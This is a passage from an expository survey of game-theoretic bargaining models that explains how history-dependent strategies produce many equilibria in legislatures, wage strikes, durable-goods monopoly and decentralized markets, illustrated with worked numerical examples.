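The class notes raise two objections to these strategies. First, members have to know the full history of proposals and votes, which is unrealistic if δ reflects their chances of re-election and newcomers keep arriving. Second, some members are indifferent about carrying out the punishment, like the players who must give everything away under unanimity. The second objection seems stronger, because parliaments usually keep public records that newcomers can read.

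Cho and Duggan (2007), in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, accept that people may settle on stationary equilibria because they are simple. But they add that long-standing institutions are where norms that depend on history could develop.

Most of the literature restricts attention to stationary strategies and leaves the other equilibria aside. Britz and Gersbach (2026) do the same in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, where they describe the multiplicity as "well-known". They study an open rule, under which another member may amend a proposal before the vote. Baron and Ferejohn's closed rule, which allows only a yes-or-no vote, leads to immediate agreement in stationary equilibrium. The open rule typically causes delay, which can do enough harm that every member would have preferred the closed rule at the outset.

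A deadline does not remove the need for such a restriction here, although a known last period leaves only one equilibrium in many repeated games. In the last period the proposer takes everything, so one period earlier every member expects 1/n and will accept δ/n in exchange for a vote. The proposer in that period can therefore choose partners according to how they behaved in the past and still keep the same share.

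With three members and δ = 0.9, the proposer in the second-to-last period keeps 0.7 and gives another member 0.3 for their vote. Before the proposer is drawn, a member whom both others would choose as a partner expects about 0.43, and a member whom neither would choose expects about 0.23. With one more period before these two, members can already reward and punish each other. *Legislative bargaining and coalition formation* (Norman, 2002) finds a continuum of equilibrium divisions once there are at least three periods. With patient members and a distant enough deadline, any division that gives everyone something can be an equilibrium.

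### Policies that apply to everyone

Members of a legislature also choose policies that apply to all of them, such as a tax rate. Suppose each member has an ideal rate, and each further step away from it hurts them more than the last. The median voter is the member whose ideal rate is in the middle. Cho and Duggan keep the random proposers, majority vote and unlimited rounds, but have members choose a point on a line instead of dividing money.

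Patience then has the opposite effect. As δ approaches 1, every policy that can pass after any history, in any subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomized strategies, approaches the median voter's ideal. Members' payoffs approach what they would get from that policy, so they lose very little from any delay. Cho and Duggan don't restrict the members to stationary strategies, and in a 2003 version of the paper they called the result an "anti-folk theorem".

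To see why the earlier punishment fails, take five members whose ideal tax rates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Suppose they all expect a rate of 40, but member 3, the median voter, proposes 30. To vote this down, three members must expect something they like better. Any higher rate is worse than 30 for members 1, 2 and 3, and any lower rate is worse for members 3, 4 and 5. Expecting a gamble over several rates wouldn't lead three members to reject 30 either, because each member likes a gamble less than getting its average rate for certain, and at least three members like that average no better than 30.

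When members divide money, there is always another division that takes from some members and makes a majority better off. The punishment depends on this, because it takes the offender's share and gives it to the others. A tax rate can't be used to punish one member alone, since any rate that is worse for member 3 is also worse for everyone on one side of member 3.

This is not yet a proof, because what follows a rejection could depend on who voted to reject. Cho and Duggan give an example in which members 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5 vote in that order on the median voter's ideal policy. Member 3 votes yes, and members 1 and 2 vote no. Member 4 prefers the proposal to what will happen if member 4 votes no. But if member 4 votes yes, member 5 will vote no, which leads to an outcome that member 4 likes even less. Member 4 therefore votes no, and the proposal fails.

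Cho and Duggan rule this out by assuming that the voting order is random, with every order possible. If the order is 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the last two voters are on opposite sides of the median voter. The proposal would fail only if both preferred the same outcome to the median voter's ideal, which is impossible. So the proposal passes at least some of the time.

The proof then uses the lowest and highest rates that can pass. Suppose that these stayed at 25 and 38 percent however patient the members became. Members 1, 2 and 3 are a majority and prefer 25 to 38, so 38 is the worst rate that can pass for each of them. For 38 to pass, at least one of the three must like it at least as much as what would follow a rejection. But after a rejection, that member has some chance of becoming the proposer and getting 30, which the member prefers. A patient member loses almost nothing by waiting, so rejecting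 38 is better. The same argument applies to any fixed range around 30, so the range of rates that can pass must shrink to 30 as δ approaches 1.

The result requires members to be patient. Cho and Duggan note that less patient members can have several equilibria, even with stationary strategies. The result also requires every member to have some chance of proposing in each period, which excludes a fixed rotation of proposers.

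### Choosing who proposes

Tasos Kalandrakis published a result in 2006 that sounds much like Proposition 2. He showed that, for any discount factor and any division of the surplus, the members' chances of proposing can be chosen so that their expected payoffs in a stationary equilibrium equal that division.

Suppose that three members have δ = 0.9 and the target division is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their probabilities of proposing must then be about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.04. Member 3 expects 0.2 if bargaining continues, so it accepts 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 now. When member 1 or 2 proposes, that member gives 0.18 to member 3 and keeps 0.82. When member 3 proposes, it gives 0.27 to member 2 and keeps 0.73. Weighted by the probabilities of proposing, the members' shares average 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Member 3 gets a fifth of the surplus despite rarely proposing, because it accepts the smallest share and the other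 two therefore always seek its vote.

Under Kalandrakis's result, reaching a different target requires changing the members' chances of proposing. In Proposition 2 those chances stay the same, and only the members' expectations of each other change. Kalandrakis's result also concerns average shares. The members in the example never pass the division 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 itself, whereas Proposition 2 supports any division as the one they vote through.

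The result also depends on having no deadline. In the example, member 3's chance of proposing must fall to zero as δ approaches 1. Ambrus and Lu (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Long Finite Horizons*, let members propose at random times before a distant deadline, and find that a member who can never propose gets nothing. If everyone can propose and a proposal needs K votes, the K members who propose least often have equal expected payoffs. With three members and simple majority rule, the two lowest payoffs must be equal, so a division of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is impossible.

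### When a decision lasts until the next one

In all of these games, bargaining ends once a proposal passes, but many real decisions remain open to change. A law on social benefits, for example, divides each year's money in the same way until a legislature amends it. Anesi and Seidmann (2015), in *Bargaining in Standing Committees with an Endogenous Default*, model this with a new surplus of 1 in every period. If a proposal passes, the members divide that period's surplus as proposed, and the division becomes the default for the next period. If the proposal fails, the existing default applies again.

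If a proposal needs less than unanimous support, patient members can sustain a wide range of divisions with stationary strategies. Anesi and Seidmann show that the committee can adopt almost any division in the first period and never amend it, as long as enough members to pass a proposal get something.

Stationary strategies can do this because they may depend on the current default. An amendment changes the default, so members can respond to it without remembering anything else. Suppose three members treat a division as settled if it gives two of them half each, and amend any other division to one of these. The current default is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and member 3 tries to win over member 1 by proposing (0.6, 0, 0.4).

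Member 1 would gain 0.1 this period by voting yes. But members 2 and 3 would then both have less than half, and whichever of them proposed next could move to (0, 0.5, 0.5). That division would last, and member 1 would lose 0.5 in every later period. Member 1 could avoid this only by proposing next and returning to a settled division. A patient member 1 therefore votes no.

Anesi and Seidmann use the same kind of reasoning to construct equilibria in which the committee immediately agrees to waste nearly all of the surplus, and does so in every period. Patient members may keep a small but secure share because they expect that if they took a larger one, others would amend the division and might leave them with nothing. In other equilibria, more than a bare majority shares the surplus, unlike in the stationary equilibrium of Baron and Ferejohn's game.

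Under unanimity, by contrast, the stationary payoffs are unique and equal to those in Baron and Ferejohn's game, and the members waste nothing. Any member can veto an amendment, so nobody has to fear losing a share the group has already agreed to.

The results still depend on whether members are dividing money or choosing a point on a line. Anesi and Seidmann cite Baron's 1996 result that when a committee with a lasting default chooses a one-dimensional policy, the outcome again moves to the median voter's ideal. Anesi and Duggan (2015) study policies with many dimensions and find a continuum of stationary equilibria close to almost any policy when members are patient. Their condition covers the division of money and any economy in which people also consume private goods. Researchers often draw conclusions from one particular equilibrium of such a model. Anesi and Duggan warn that this implicitly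 selects one equilibrium from a very large set.

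## Wage disputes and sellers of durable goods

In a committee, a deviating proposal fails because the members can promise a better deal to those it gives too little. Two people bargaining alone have no such third party, and Rubinstein's game has only one equilibrium division. But small changes to that game make the other divisions equilibria too, and the smallest change is to require the players to divide money in whole cents.

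### Whole cents and one-minute rounds

Binmore and colleagues' example of a dollar divided into whole cents extends to much larger sums if offers come quickly. At 10% annual interest, waiting one minute for $30,000 costs about 0.6 cents, so a player who expects that amount can credibly refuse an offer one cent lower.

Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, give the general condition. Suppose both players always propose the same division and refuse anything below their share of it, a plan that relies on empty threats in Rubinstein's game. With a smallest unit g and a total sum A, this plan is subgame perfect for every division of the money if

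g > (1 − δ)A.

The right-hand side is the cost of waiting one period for the whole sum. With one-cent units and 10% annual interest, the condition holds for sums up to $36.50 if offers come a day apart, $876 if they come an hour apart, and about $52,600 if they come a minute apart.

The players can also waste time before agreeing. For any round and almost any division, there is an equilibrium in which they agree on that division in that round. Until then, each proposer demands everything, because the other player would respond to any smaller demand by holding out for the whole sum.

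The coin matters less when the sum is larger. Van Damme and colleagues prove that a player's best and worst equilibrium payoffs differ by less than g/(1 − δ), which is about $52,600 for one-minute rounds. That is about half a percent of a $10 million dispute.

A known deadline also narrows the range of equilibrium divisions. In the last round, the proposer can take all but one cent. If waiting costs less than a cent, that player refuses any smaller amount in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The player due to propose last therefore gets nearly everything, minus any interest lost by waiting. If money is infinitely divisible, the split under a distant deadline is instead close to Rubinstein's.

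Van Damme and colleagues object that Rubinstein's model includes one tiny influence (a minute's interest) but leaves out another that works against it (a cent). They don't suggest that real bargainers care about either.

### A union that can strike

In wage negotiations, a union and a firm can still affect each other's income while they disagree. Haller and Holden (1990), in *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining*, and Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, treat refusing an offer and going on strike as separate decisions, so a union that refuses an offer can tell its members to keep working at the old wage.

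Suppose a firm earns 1 in every period that its employees work, and the old wage is w₀. The union and the firm take turns proposing a new wage, which will apply forever once they agree. After each refusal, the union decides whether to strike for that period. If it strikes, both sides get 0. If it doesn't, the employees get w₀ and the firm keeps 1 − w₀. Both sides know all of this and have the same discount factor δ. Payoffs are discounted averages per period, so a wage of 0.6 starting this period is worth 0.6 to the employees, and the same wage starting next period, after a strike, is worth 0.6δ.

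The lowest equilibrium wage is w₀. The union can always secure that much by refusing every offer and never striking. If everyone expects it never to strike, the firm has no reason to pay more.

To find the highest wage, let L be the lowest payoff the firm gets in any equilibrium when it is the firm's turn to propose. When the union proposes, the firm can refuse. At worst, the union then strikes, and the firm earns nothing this period but gets at least L from the next period on. The firm is therefore sure of at least δL, so the union can get at most 1 − δL.

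When the firm proposes, a union that refuses gets at most w₀ this period and 1 − δL afterwards. It accepts any wage above (1 − δ)w₀ + δ(1 − δL), which means that

L ≥ 1 − (1 − δ)w₀ − δ(1 − δL), or L ≥ (1 − w₀)/(1 + δ).

No equilibrium wage can then exceed (1 + δw₀)/(1 + δ) when the union proposes, or (δ + w₀)/(1 + δ) when the firm proposes.

The union can reach these limits by striking selectively. It strikes after the firm refuses its demand but keeps working after it refuses the firm's offer. Striking after every refusal would give the union less, because a strike after its own refusal lowers its payoff from refusing. The two sides would then be playing Rubinstein's game, and the union would get only 1/(1 + δ) as proposer.

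If the old wage is 0.4, δ = 0.9 and the union proposes first, the equilibrium wage can be anything from 0.4 to about 0.716. In the equilibrium with the highest wage, the union demands 0.716 and the firm accepts. If the firm refused, it would earn nothing for one period and then have to offer 0.684, leaving it 0.316 a period. Discounted for the one-period delay, that is worth 0.284 a period, the same as the firm keeps by accepting.

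The strike threat must also be credible, since striking costs the employees their old wage of 0.4 for that period. If the union failed to strike when it should, it would lose its reputation for striking, and the wage would stay at 0.4. Striking brings 0 now and 0.684 from the next period on, which is worth 0.616, so the employees prefer to strike. In general, the threat is credible if δ² ≥ w₀. A union with a higher old wage loses more by striking, so it must be more patient for its threat to be credible.

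### Strikes between people who know everything

In the equilibria above, the union threatens to strike but never has to. Fernandez and Glazer show that there are also equilibria with several periods of strikes before an agreement, even though both sides are rational and fully informed.

In the same example, suppose the union demands the firm's entire revenue in periods 1 and 3, and the firm offers a wage of zero in period 2. Each refuses the other's proposals, and the union strikes in all three periods. In period 4 the firm offers 0.58 and the union accepts. The strike destroys 27% of the total value and leaves the union with 0.423 and the firm with 0.306. If they had agreed on the same wage at the start, the union would have received 0.58 and the firm 0.42.

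Neither side can end the strike early on better terms. If the union stopped striking or lowered its demand, both sides would expect it never to strike again, and it would get at most 0.4. If the firm made a serious offer in period 2, the union would take this as weakness and hold out for 0.684. The firm would then keep 0.316, less than the 0.340 it can expect at that point by waiting until period 4.

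The strike can't last a fourth period, because the union must get at least 0.4 and the firm at least 0.284, a total of 0.684, and only 0.656 remains after four periods of strikes.

Making offers more often doesn't get rid of the strikes. As the time between offers shrinks, the two minimum payoffs approach 0.4 and 0.3, so a strike can still destroy up to 30% of the value. At 10% interest, that is a strike of about three and a half years. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) reports that strikes in the United States have lasted about 40 days on average, and that strikes occur in only 10 to 20 percent of contract negotiations. In the model, well-informed people can get stuck in a strike, but the outcome can be anything from no strike to one far longer than most real strikes.

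Finding the exact limits is harder when one side is more patient. Houba and Wen (2006), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences*, address a problem that Bolt found in Fernandez and Glazer's analysis. Suppose the union's discount factor is 0.9 and the firm's is 0.8. In the equilibrium that was supposed to be worst for the firm, the firm makes an acceptable offer and keeps 0.214. But it could get 0.257 by making an unacceptable offer and paying the old wage for another period. The impatient firm cares more about low wages now and the patient union more about high wages later, so both can gain by postponing a new contract while the employees keep working. Houba and Wen find the firm's lowest equilibrium payoff in such cases, but it has no simple formula.

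### What people can do while they disagree

Busch and Wen replace the strike decision with a general disagreement game, which the players play after each refusal. The players bargain over a surplus of 1 per period, and an agreement fixes their shares for good. Busch and Wen assume that no outcome of the disagreement game gives the players more than 1 in total, and set each player's minimax payoff to 0.

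The range of equilibrium agreements depends on how much a player can credibly earn during disagreement. For player 2 this amount is

h₂ = max over a of [ u₂(a) − player 1's gain from deviating at a ],

where a is a pair of actions in the disagreement game and u₂(a) is what player 2 earns from it. The second term is there because player 1 may have to act against their own immediate interest. Player 2 must then compensate player 1 in the next offer, and every unit of compensation comes out of player 2's own share.

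A high h₂ makes refusing attractive to player 2, so player 1 has to offer more. Player 1's payoff as first proposer can't fall below (1 − h₂)/(1 + δ). As δ approaches 1, the lower bounds for the two players become

(1 − h₂)/2 for player 1 and (1 − h₁)/2 for player 2.

By Busch and Wen's theorem, any feasible pair of payoffs above both bounds is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if the players are patient enough. The strike model fits this formula. A union that keeps working earns w₀ during disagreement, and the firm cannot deviate, so the bound for a patient firm is (1 − w₀)/2, or 0.3 in the example.

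Two of their examples show how much depends on the disagreement game. Both are Prisoner's Dilemmas, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| While they disagree | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | −0.2, 0.6 | −1.1, 0.9 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.9, −1.1 |
| Neither cooperates | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In game A, player 2 earns 0.6 when only player 1 cooperates, and player 1 could gain 0.2 by defecting, so h₂ = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. By symmetry h₁ is also 0.4, and patient players can agree on any division that gives each more than 0.3. At δ = 0.9, the first proposer's share can be as low as 0.316, compared with 0.526 in Rubinstein's game. If player 2 has refused and player 1 has then cooperated alone, player 2's next offer includes an extra 0.022 per period, which exactly makes up for player 1's loss of 0.2. Patient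 players may also cooperate forever without reaching an agreement, in which case each gets 0.4 and they waste a fifth of the surplus.

In game B, a player who cooperates alone could gain 1.1 by defecting, while the other earns 0.9. When both cooperate, each earns 0.4 and could gain 0.5 by defecting. No outcome gives a player more than the compensation the other would need, so h₁ and h₂ are both 0. The only equilibrium outcome is then immediate agreement on Rubinstein's split. Busch and Wen prove that the equilibrium outcome is unique exactly when h₁ and h₂ are both 0.

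If the players repeated game B and could not sign a contract, they could cooperate under Friedman's threat for any δ of at least 5/9. The chance to sign a contract removes this possibility. In a repeated game, the players can spread a reward over many later periods, but here the equilibrium that is worst for a player ends in agreement at the next offer, so that offer must contain the entire reward.

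The theorem assumes that players can observe each other's actions, including the probabilities they use when they randomize. Busch and Wen say that without this assumption the range of outcomes is generally narrower but can still include many of them.

### The Coase conjecture

If one player doesn't know how much the other is willing to pay, a two-person bargain can also have many equilibrium outcomes even when the players can't do anything during disagreement. Economists have studied this mainly through models of a monopolist selling a durable good, such as land or a machine, that each customer buys only once.

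The seller names a price each period, and customers either buy or wait. Suppose the good costs nothing to produce and customers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same analysis applies to a single buyer whose value is equally likely to be any number in that range. Because values are private, economists use versions of subgame-perfect equilibrium that also specify what the seller believes after each refusal.

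If the seller could name only one price p, a fraction 1 − p of the customers would buy, and the profit would be p(1 − p). The profit is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. Nancy Stokey showed in 1979 that a seller who could commit to a schedule of future prices would do no better than to charge 1/2 forever.

Without such a commitment, the plan fails, because once the customers with values above 1/2 have bought, the seller can earn more only by cutting the price. Customers foresee this, so many of them wait. Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a seller who can change the price very often will have to start with a price close to cost and will sell to everyone almost at once. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, illustrate this with the owner of a mineral spring who can pump water at no cost and change the price at will. They prove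 the conjecture for equilibria in which customers use stationary strategies, meaning that whether they buy depends only on the current price.

For values between 0 and 1, Stokey found a stationary equilibrium with a simple formula. When the remaining customers have values up to v, the seller charges vs/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − δ), and those with values above v/(1 + s) buy. At δ = 0.99, s is 0.1. The opening price is 1/11, or about 0.09, and only customers with values above 10/11 buy at once. A customer with a value of exactly 10/11 gains 0.818 by buying now. The price falls to 0.083 in the next period, so buying then would gain 0.826, which is also worth 0.818 today.

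The seller's profit in this equilibrium is half the opening price, or about 0.045 in this example. At an annual interest rate of 10%, the opening price is 0.042 with weekly offers and 0.016 with daily offers. The seller therefore earns about 0.02 with weekly offers and 0.01 with daily offers, compared with 0.25 with commitment.

### How a seller can keep the price high

Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, reversed Coase's conclusion by allowing history-dependent strategies. They proved that as the time between offers approaches zero, the seller's equilibrium profit can be anything between zero and the static monopoly profit, which is 1/4 in this example.

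The seller in their construction starts at some price and lowers it very slowly. Customers expect the seller to keep to this schedule as long as the seller has always done so. After any departure, everyone switches to the stationary equilibrium, in which the seller earns almost nothing.

Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and falls by 1% a year, while the interest rate is 10%. Only customers who gain little from buying now benefit from waiting. A customer with value v buys once the price has fallen to v/1.1, so everyone with a value above 0.55 buys immediately. These sales bring in 0.225, and later sales add about 0.023 in present value. The total is about 0.248, close to the maximum of 0.25.

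After the first day, the seller may be tempted to cut the price to reach the remaining customers sooner. If those customers' values go up to v, keeping to the schedule is worth about 0.076v², while departing from it earns at most the stationary profit, which is 0.021v² with weekly offers and 0.008v² with daily ones. The seller therefore keeps to the schedule. Both amounts are proportional to v², so this holds however few customers are left.

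The price has to decline slowly because, if it stayed at 0.5 forever, nobody would buy after the first day and the seller would have nothing to lose by cutting it. The slow decline produces a small but steady flow of sales, which makes the seller's reputation worth keeping. Equilibria with lower profits work the same way but start at a lower price. For example, an opening price of 0.2 gives a profit of about 0.16.

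More frequent offers can help the seller because they reduce the profit in the stationary equilibrium, which makes the punishment harsher. When offers are less frequent or the players less patient, the punishment may be too weak to support the full monopoly profit. Sunakawa (2012), in *Sustainable Pricing in a Durable Goods Monopoly*, finds that the seller can then sustain prices between the monopoly price and cost.

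The seller still cannot earn more than 1/4 in any equilibrium, because customers with high values can always behave like customers with lower ones. The total surplus would be 1/2 if everyone bought at once. When the seller earns close to 1/4, customers get about 1/8, and nearly 1/8 is lost because customers with low values buy late.

The equilibria also depend on who makes the offers. If a single buyer makes all of them, the only equilibrium price is the seller's cost. Ausubel and colleagues report that many equilibria remain if the two sides take turns, but that a buyer with the highest possible value must keep at least half of that value. In the example, a seller can still earn close to 1/4, since a price of 1/2 leaves such a buyer exactly half.

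Whether the Coase conjecture holds in this example therefore depends on whether customers use stationary strategies. Ausubel and colleagues think it is wrong to assume they do. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same assumption would rule out all cooperation.

The assumption also affects how well the model explains strikes. A union that doesn't know how much a firm can afford is in the seller's position, and firms that can pay more settle sooner. With stationary strategies and daily offers, these strikes may be shorter than the 40-day average. They can last longer if the firm's willingness to settle also depends on how quickly the union has conceded, but the model then permits many durations.

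### When every customer is worth serving

The folk theorem fails in the gap case, where even the lowest customer value exceeds the seller's cost by some fixed amount. In an example from Gul and colleagues, half of the customers value the good at 3 and half at 1, and production costs nothing. With δ = 1/2, in the only equilibrium outcome, the seller charges 2 in the first period and 1 in the second. Customers who value the good at 3 buy at 2 because their gain of 1 equals the gain of 2 from waiting, discounted by half.

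For other discount factors, the first price is 3 − 2δ and the second is still 1. At δ = 0.99, the seller starts at 1.02 and earns about 1.005 per customer, compared with 1.5 for a seller who could commit to a price of 3.

Threats fail here because selling has a definite end. Every customer will accept any price below 1, so the seller can always get almost 1 from each of them. Once no more than a third of the remaining customers have the high value, even a seller with full commitment couldn't do better, so the seller charges 1 and sells to everyone, whatever has happened before. This determines what customers expect in the period before, and so on back to the start, much as a known last period does in a repeated game. When values reach down to cost, selling has no definite end, because some customers always remain who would pay a little more than cost.

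Gul and colleagues argue that values reaching down to cost are the relevant case, although nobody could tell a lowest value of zero from one of 0.001. In most markets some people value the good at less than it costs to make, and the seller keeps cutting the price until it reaches customers who value the good only slightly above cost.

The outcome can also be indeterminate in the gap case if the seller can vary what each customer gets. Li (2025), in *Coasian Dynamics with Set-Valued Allocative Efficiency*, studies a seller of information, such as a dataset, who can add records at no cost, while customers can ignore the ones they don't need. Suppose a small firm would pay 1 for either a basic or a full dataset, while a large firm values the basic one at 1.5 and the full one at 3. When only small firms are left, the seller gets 1 from each of them with either version, but its choice affects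 what large firms will pay earlier. A patient large firm will pay up to about 2.5 for the full version now if it expects the last offer to be the basic version, but only about 1 if it expects the last offer to be the full version.

Customers can therefore reward or punish the seller by changing which last offer they expect. Li proves that patient players can sustain a range of profits this way. The range disappears if larger versions cost more to produce, as with most physical goods, or if customers have to use everything they buy.

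### How a rival can raise the price

A second seller can raise the price rather than push it down further. Gul's *Noncooperative collusion in durable goods oligopoly* (1987) shows that, as offers become more frequent, several sellers can together earn the full profit of a monopolist who can commit to a price. Ausubel and Deneckere's *One is Almost Enough for Monopoly* (1987) reaches a similar result.

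A second seller makes a stronger threat possible. In the example with values of 3 and 1, a lone seller could always earn almost 1 per customer, so no threat could push its profit below that. But two sellers of the same good can always end up in the Bertrand outcome, in which they undercut each other until the price equals cost and neither earns a profit.

Suppose both sellers charge 2.9 for thirty years and then charge 1. At 10% interest, customers with a value of 3 buy at once, because a gain of 2 in thirty years is worth slightly less today than the 0.1 they gain by buying now. The sellers together earn about 1.475 per customer, close to the 1.5 that a committed monopolist would get.

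If one seller cuts the price early, customers expect both to charge zero the following week. They will therefore buy from the price-cutter only if the price is less than what they would lose by waiting a week. For a customer who values the good at 3, that means a price below 0.006. Undercutting brings in almost nothing, while a seller who keeps to the plan can still expect half of the later sales.

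Ausubel and Deneckere find that a potential rival may be enough to give a monopolist a reason to keep its price high, for example if the rival would enter the market after a price cut.

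## Markets where many buyers and sellers bargain in pairs

Two sellers of a durable good can keep its price high by threatening each other with a price war. Competition seems more likely to determine the price when several buyers want a single good from one seller. Suppose three buyers each value the good at 1, and the seller has no use for it. The competitive price is the one at which demand equals supply. At any price below 1, all three buyers want the only unit, so the competitive price is 1 and the seller gets the whole surplus.

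In many markets, people set prices by meeting in pairs, making offers, and trying someone else if they can't agree. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1990), in *Decentralized Trading, Strategic Behaviour and the Walrasian Outcome*, asked whether this leads to the competitive price when there are finitely many traders and they lose nothing by waiting. They found that the competitive outcome is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if traders' behaviour depends only on who is still in the market and on the date. If traders also respond to their partner's identity and to past events, there are other equilibria too.

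### When traders ignore the past

One seller and three buyers are enough to show both results. In each period, the seller is randomly matched with one buyer, and one of the two, chosen by a coin toss, proposes a price. If the other accepts, they trade and the game ends. Otherwise, the seller is randomly matched again in the next period. Nobody discounts the future, so the discount factor δ is 1.

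Let V be the seller's continuation payoff if today's meeting fails. If behaviour depends only on who is present and on the date, then V and the buyers' continuation payoffs are the same whatever the two traders say to each other today. The buyers' continuation payoffs add up to at most 1 − V, so they average at most (1 − V)/3. A buyer accepts any price that leaves slightly more than his or her continuation payoff. When the seller proposes, the seller can therefore get at least 1 − (1 − V)/3 on average, and when a buyer proposes, the seller can get V by refusing. The seller's payoff today is then at least

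½[1 − (1 − V)/3] + ½V = 1 − ⅔(1 − V).

The seller's shortfall from 1 today is therefore at most two-thirds of next period's shortfall, which is at most two-thirds of the one after that, and so on. Since the shortfall never exceeds 1, it must be zero. The same argument works with two buyers, where the fraction is three-quarters. With one buyer the fraction is 1, so the argument no longer shows that the shortfall is zero, and any price is possible.

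### Reserving the good for one buyer

The proof relies on the buyers having to share 1 − V, so they can't all have good prospects. But if traders respond to past events, whichever buyer the seller tries to overcharge can have excellent prospects immediately afterwards. The following strategies use this to support a price of 0.3, with buyer 1 as the designated buyer.

1. When the seller meets the designated buyer, whoever proposes names the expected price, and the other accepts.
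2. When the seller meets anyone else, they don't trade. The seller asks for 1 or the buyer offers 0, and the other refuses.
3. If the seller names any other price, the buyer who hears it refuses and becomes the designated buyer, at a price of 0.
4. If a buyer names any other price, the seller refuses. A different buyer becomes the designated buyer, at a price of 1.

The table shows what happens to a trader who proposes something else, and what the others must know for the punishment to work.

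| Departure | What follows | Effect on the trader who departs | What others must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller asks buyer 1 for 0.5 | Buyer 1 refuses and later pays 0 | The seller gets 0 instead of 0.3 | Buyer 1 must remember the meeting |
| The seller offers the good to buyer 2 for 0.9 | Buyer 2 refuses and later pays 0 | The seller gets 0 instead of 0.3 | Buyer 1 must learn of a meeting between two other people |
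| Buyer 1 offers 0.2 | The seller refuses, and buyer 2 later pays 1 | Buyer 1 gets 0 instead of 0.7 | Buyer 2 must learn what buyer 1 offered |
| Buyer 2 offers 0.5 | The seller refuses, and buyer 3 later pays 1 | Buyer 2 gets 0, as before | Buyer 3 must learn what buyer 2 offered |

Traders can't gain by responding differently to offers either. Refusing the expected price only postpones the same trade, which leaves the trader no worse off. Accepting an improper offer is never better than refusing it, because a buyer who refuses gets the good for 0 and a seller who refuses gets 1. The punishments are credible for the same reasons. If the seller is due to sell for 0 and asks for more, the price will again be 0. A buyer who is due to pay 1 and offers less will lose the good to someone else. As in bargaining under unanimity, some of the punishers are only indifferent between punishing and not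 punishing.

The last row shows why competition doesn't push the price up. Buyer 2 outbids buyer 1 by offering 0.5, but the seller refuses because the bid leads everyone to expect a price of 1. The same strategies work for any price between 0 and 1 and for any designated buyer. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) covers decentralized markets of this kind in detail.

Three of the four punishments require people to know about meetings they did not attend. If buyer 1 never learned that the seller had approached buyer 2, buyer 1 would still pay 0.3, and the seller could try to overcharge buyer 2 without risk. Traders could plausibly have this information in a market with a few dealers who talk to each other, but this is unlikely in a large city.

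### Steady flows and very large markets

Rubinstein and Wolinsky had already questioned the competitive prediction in 1985, using a model of a market that traders keep entering. A new buyer and a new seller replace each pair that trades, so the numbers of buyers and sellers waiting stay constant. Traders lose something by waiting, but the loss can be arbitrarily small.

Suppose that 100 sellers and 200 buyers are waiting. Each meeting pairs one seller with one buyer, so a seller meets partners twice as often as a buyer does. If traders ignore the past and each side is equally likely to propose, a pair splits equally the gain from agreeing now instead of searching further. A seller has twice as many chances to make this gain, so a seller's expected payoff is twice a buyer's. As the waiting cost vanishes, the sum of the two payoffs approaches 1, so the price approaches 2/3.

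The model leads to a single price that depends on how often traders meet, so this result is not a folk theorem. The price need not equal the competitive price of 1, even when there are twice as many buyers as sellers.

*Bargaining, Coalitions and Competition* (Dagan, Serrano and Volij, 1996) reviews the dispute that followed. Douglas Gale replied in 1986 with a model that had a different bargaining procedure and a continuum of traders, so many that no individual affects the market. In that model, the bargaining equilibria and the competitive equilibria coincide.

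Andrew McLennan and Hugo Sonnenschein, who extended Gale's work in 1991, argued that even the 1985 result was competitive. Buyers and sellers enter in equal numbers, so any price between 0 and 1 balances supply and demand among the newcomers. Dagan and colleagues reject this interpretation because the balance might not hold if traders departed from their equilibrium behaviour.

Dagan and colleagues also reach competitive outcomes in a model where groups of any finite size can trade. They point out that all the continuum models, including their own, require that traders not observe each other's histories. This rules out punishments like those in the table. In their model and Gale's, it doesn't matter whether traders can see each other's current goods and preferences. Gale later reviewed the 1990 paper in a book on competition and took it as further evidence of how important anonymity and Markov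 (stationary) strategies are.

### Two buyers who value the good differently

The strategies that reserve the good for one buyer assume that traders do not discount future payoffs. If they do, the outcome depends on who decides which traders meet. Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed that when the seller is matched at random with identical buyers, any discounting leaves only one equilibrium outcome. With three buyers and a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the seller gets about 0.985. Waiting for a designated buyer reduces the surplus, and both the seller and any buyer who is turned away must gain something by not trading at once. The lost surplus and these gains all come out of the designated buyer's share, leaving that buyer almost nothing. But if the seller can choose whom to approach, a patient seller's payoff can be anything from 1/2 to 1.

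Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2025), study a market where two buyers value the seller's good differently. Suppose it is worth 100 to the high buyer and 80 to the low buyer. In each round the seller approaches one of them, and a coin toss decides who proposes a price. Everyone knows what happened in earlier rounds.

The outside option principle, which economists use widely, predicts that an alternative will affect a bargain only if it is better than what the bargain would bring anyway. If only the high buyer existed, the seller would get 50 on average. The low buyer would pay up to 80, so the high buyer should have to pay 80. If the low buyer's value were 40, the price should stay at 50.

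In the Markov equilibrium, the outcome gets closer to this prediction as the players become more patient. At δ = 0.99 the seller gets about 79.2 and approaches the low buyer only 3% of the time, but that is enough to make the high buyer pay nearly 80.

However, a patient seller can get any price from 50 to 100 in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The price can't be lower than 50, because the seller can always keep bargaining with the high buyer, and a two-person bargain has only one outcome.

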